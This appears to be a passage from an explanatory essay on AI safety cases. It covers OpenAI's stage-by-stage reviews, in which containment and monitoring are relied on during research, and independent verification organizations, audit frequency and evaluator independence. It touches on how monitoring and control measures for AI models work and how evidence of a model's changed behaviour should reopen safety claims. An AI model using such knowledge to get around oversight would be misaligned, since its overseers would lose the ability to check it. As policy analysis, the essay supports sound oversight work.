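A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. The argument starts with a main claim, breaks it down into smaller claims and connects each one to evidence. If a piece of evidence no longer holds, anyone who knows this can trace which claims depended on it.

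Suppose the imagined developer's main claim is that a release with a serious flaw reaches users less than once every two years. The expected rate is at first once every two and a half years, which supports the claim. Then a supplier's update doubles the AI reviewer's miss rate from 20 to 40 percent, so four flawed releases a year reach the manager instead of two. If the manager still misses 20 percent of them, one reaches users about every 15 months, and the main claim is false. The manager's miss rate hasn't changed, and the AI reviewer's coincident-failure ratio may not have changed either, if the reviewer now misses twice as many flaws of every kind. The developer would notice only if the AI reviewer's new miss rate automatically reopened the main claim.

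The manager's 20 percent should also be rechecked, because the new AI reviewer may let through different kinds of flaws. A safety case is hard to keep current because one change can affect several claims.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It describes full safety cases as a goal, because unexpected behaviour at each new level of capability makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put these practices into formal rules.

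OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed in November, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI staff and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't think training a model to behave well is enough to prevent harm. Once staff start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's behaviour, along with classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) and monitoring.

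A new review at each stage makes sense because evidence that a sealed environment contained a model is a weak reason to trust it outside. But conditions can also change between reviews. The discovery that graders had read a model's reasoning should have reopened any safety claim that relied on that reasoning, whatever stage the model had reached. OpenAI does investigate some such evidence after the fact. For its most advanced models, it re-examines alerts from internal use before release to see whether the model's underlying behaviour has changed.

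A developer that writes its own safety case can still choose favourable evidence. Redwood found OpenAI's account of the grading mistake very reasonable if it gave the company the benefit of the doubt. If Redwood assumed that OpenAI was selecting evidence to reassure people, it found the account "absolutely not convincing". Some of the missing information, such as the scale of the training, was commercially sensitive. With more outside access, reviewers' conclusions would depend less on what they assume about OpenAI's motives.

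### Who checks the developer

An independent verification organization (IVO) is an outside body that would assess whether an AI system meets set requirements. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have too much control over outside assessments. Outside evaluators usually get access because a developer invites or pays them, and the developer largely decides what they test, how much they see and what they may publish. Some evaluators have also had very little time to do the work.

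A developer that can replace its evaluator after a bad report has some influence over the next report, so the evaluator is not fully independent. Kalkar and colleagues therefore look at ways to separate the party that pays from the party that evaluates, such as a fund that collects money and pays qualified IVOs. Developers could still pay for evaluations without choosing who receives the money. The fund's administrator would have considerable power, so it would also need to be independent of the developers.

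In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing outside evaluators inside their companies with privileges similar to employees'. This should give the evaluators better information. However, Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten evaluators' independence, and they warn against evaluations on the developer's terms.

They also want each finding to cover only a specific version, setting and use, so an approval of last month's AI reviewer shouldn't carry over to this month's update. Because one-off checks go out of date, they argue that verification should continue after deployment and take account of incidents.

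New US laws mostly require much less frequent checks. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risks from 2028. California has created an official status for independent verification organizations (IVOs) but doesn't require developers to use one. The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months. A lapse that only the audit could find would go unnoticed for six months on average in Illinois and three under the federal bill.

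Outside verifiers would therefore do more good by checking a developer's continuous tests than by trying to replace them with an annual visit. The imagined developer could guarantee an IVO the right to publish and give it a three-year contract that the developer can't cancel because of a bad report. The IVO would receive the nightly hashes, plant some releases of its own and recompute the authority map every quarter from the raw permissions. If any IVO staff have accounts on the developer's systems, the map should include those staff too.
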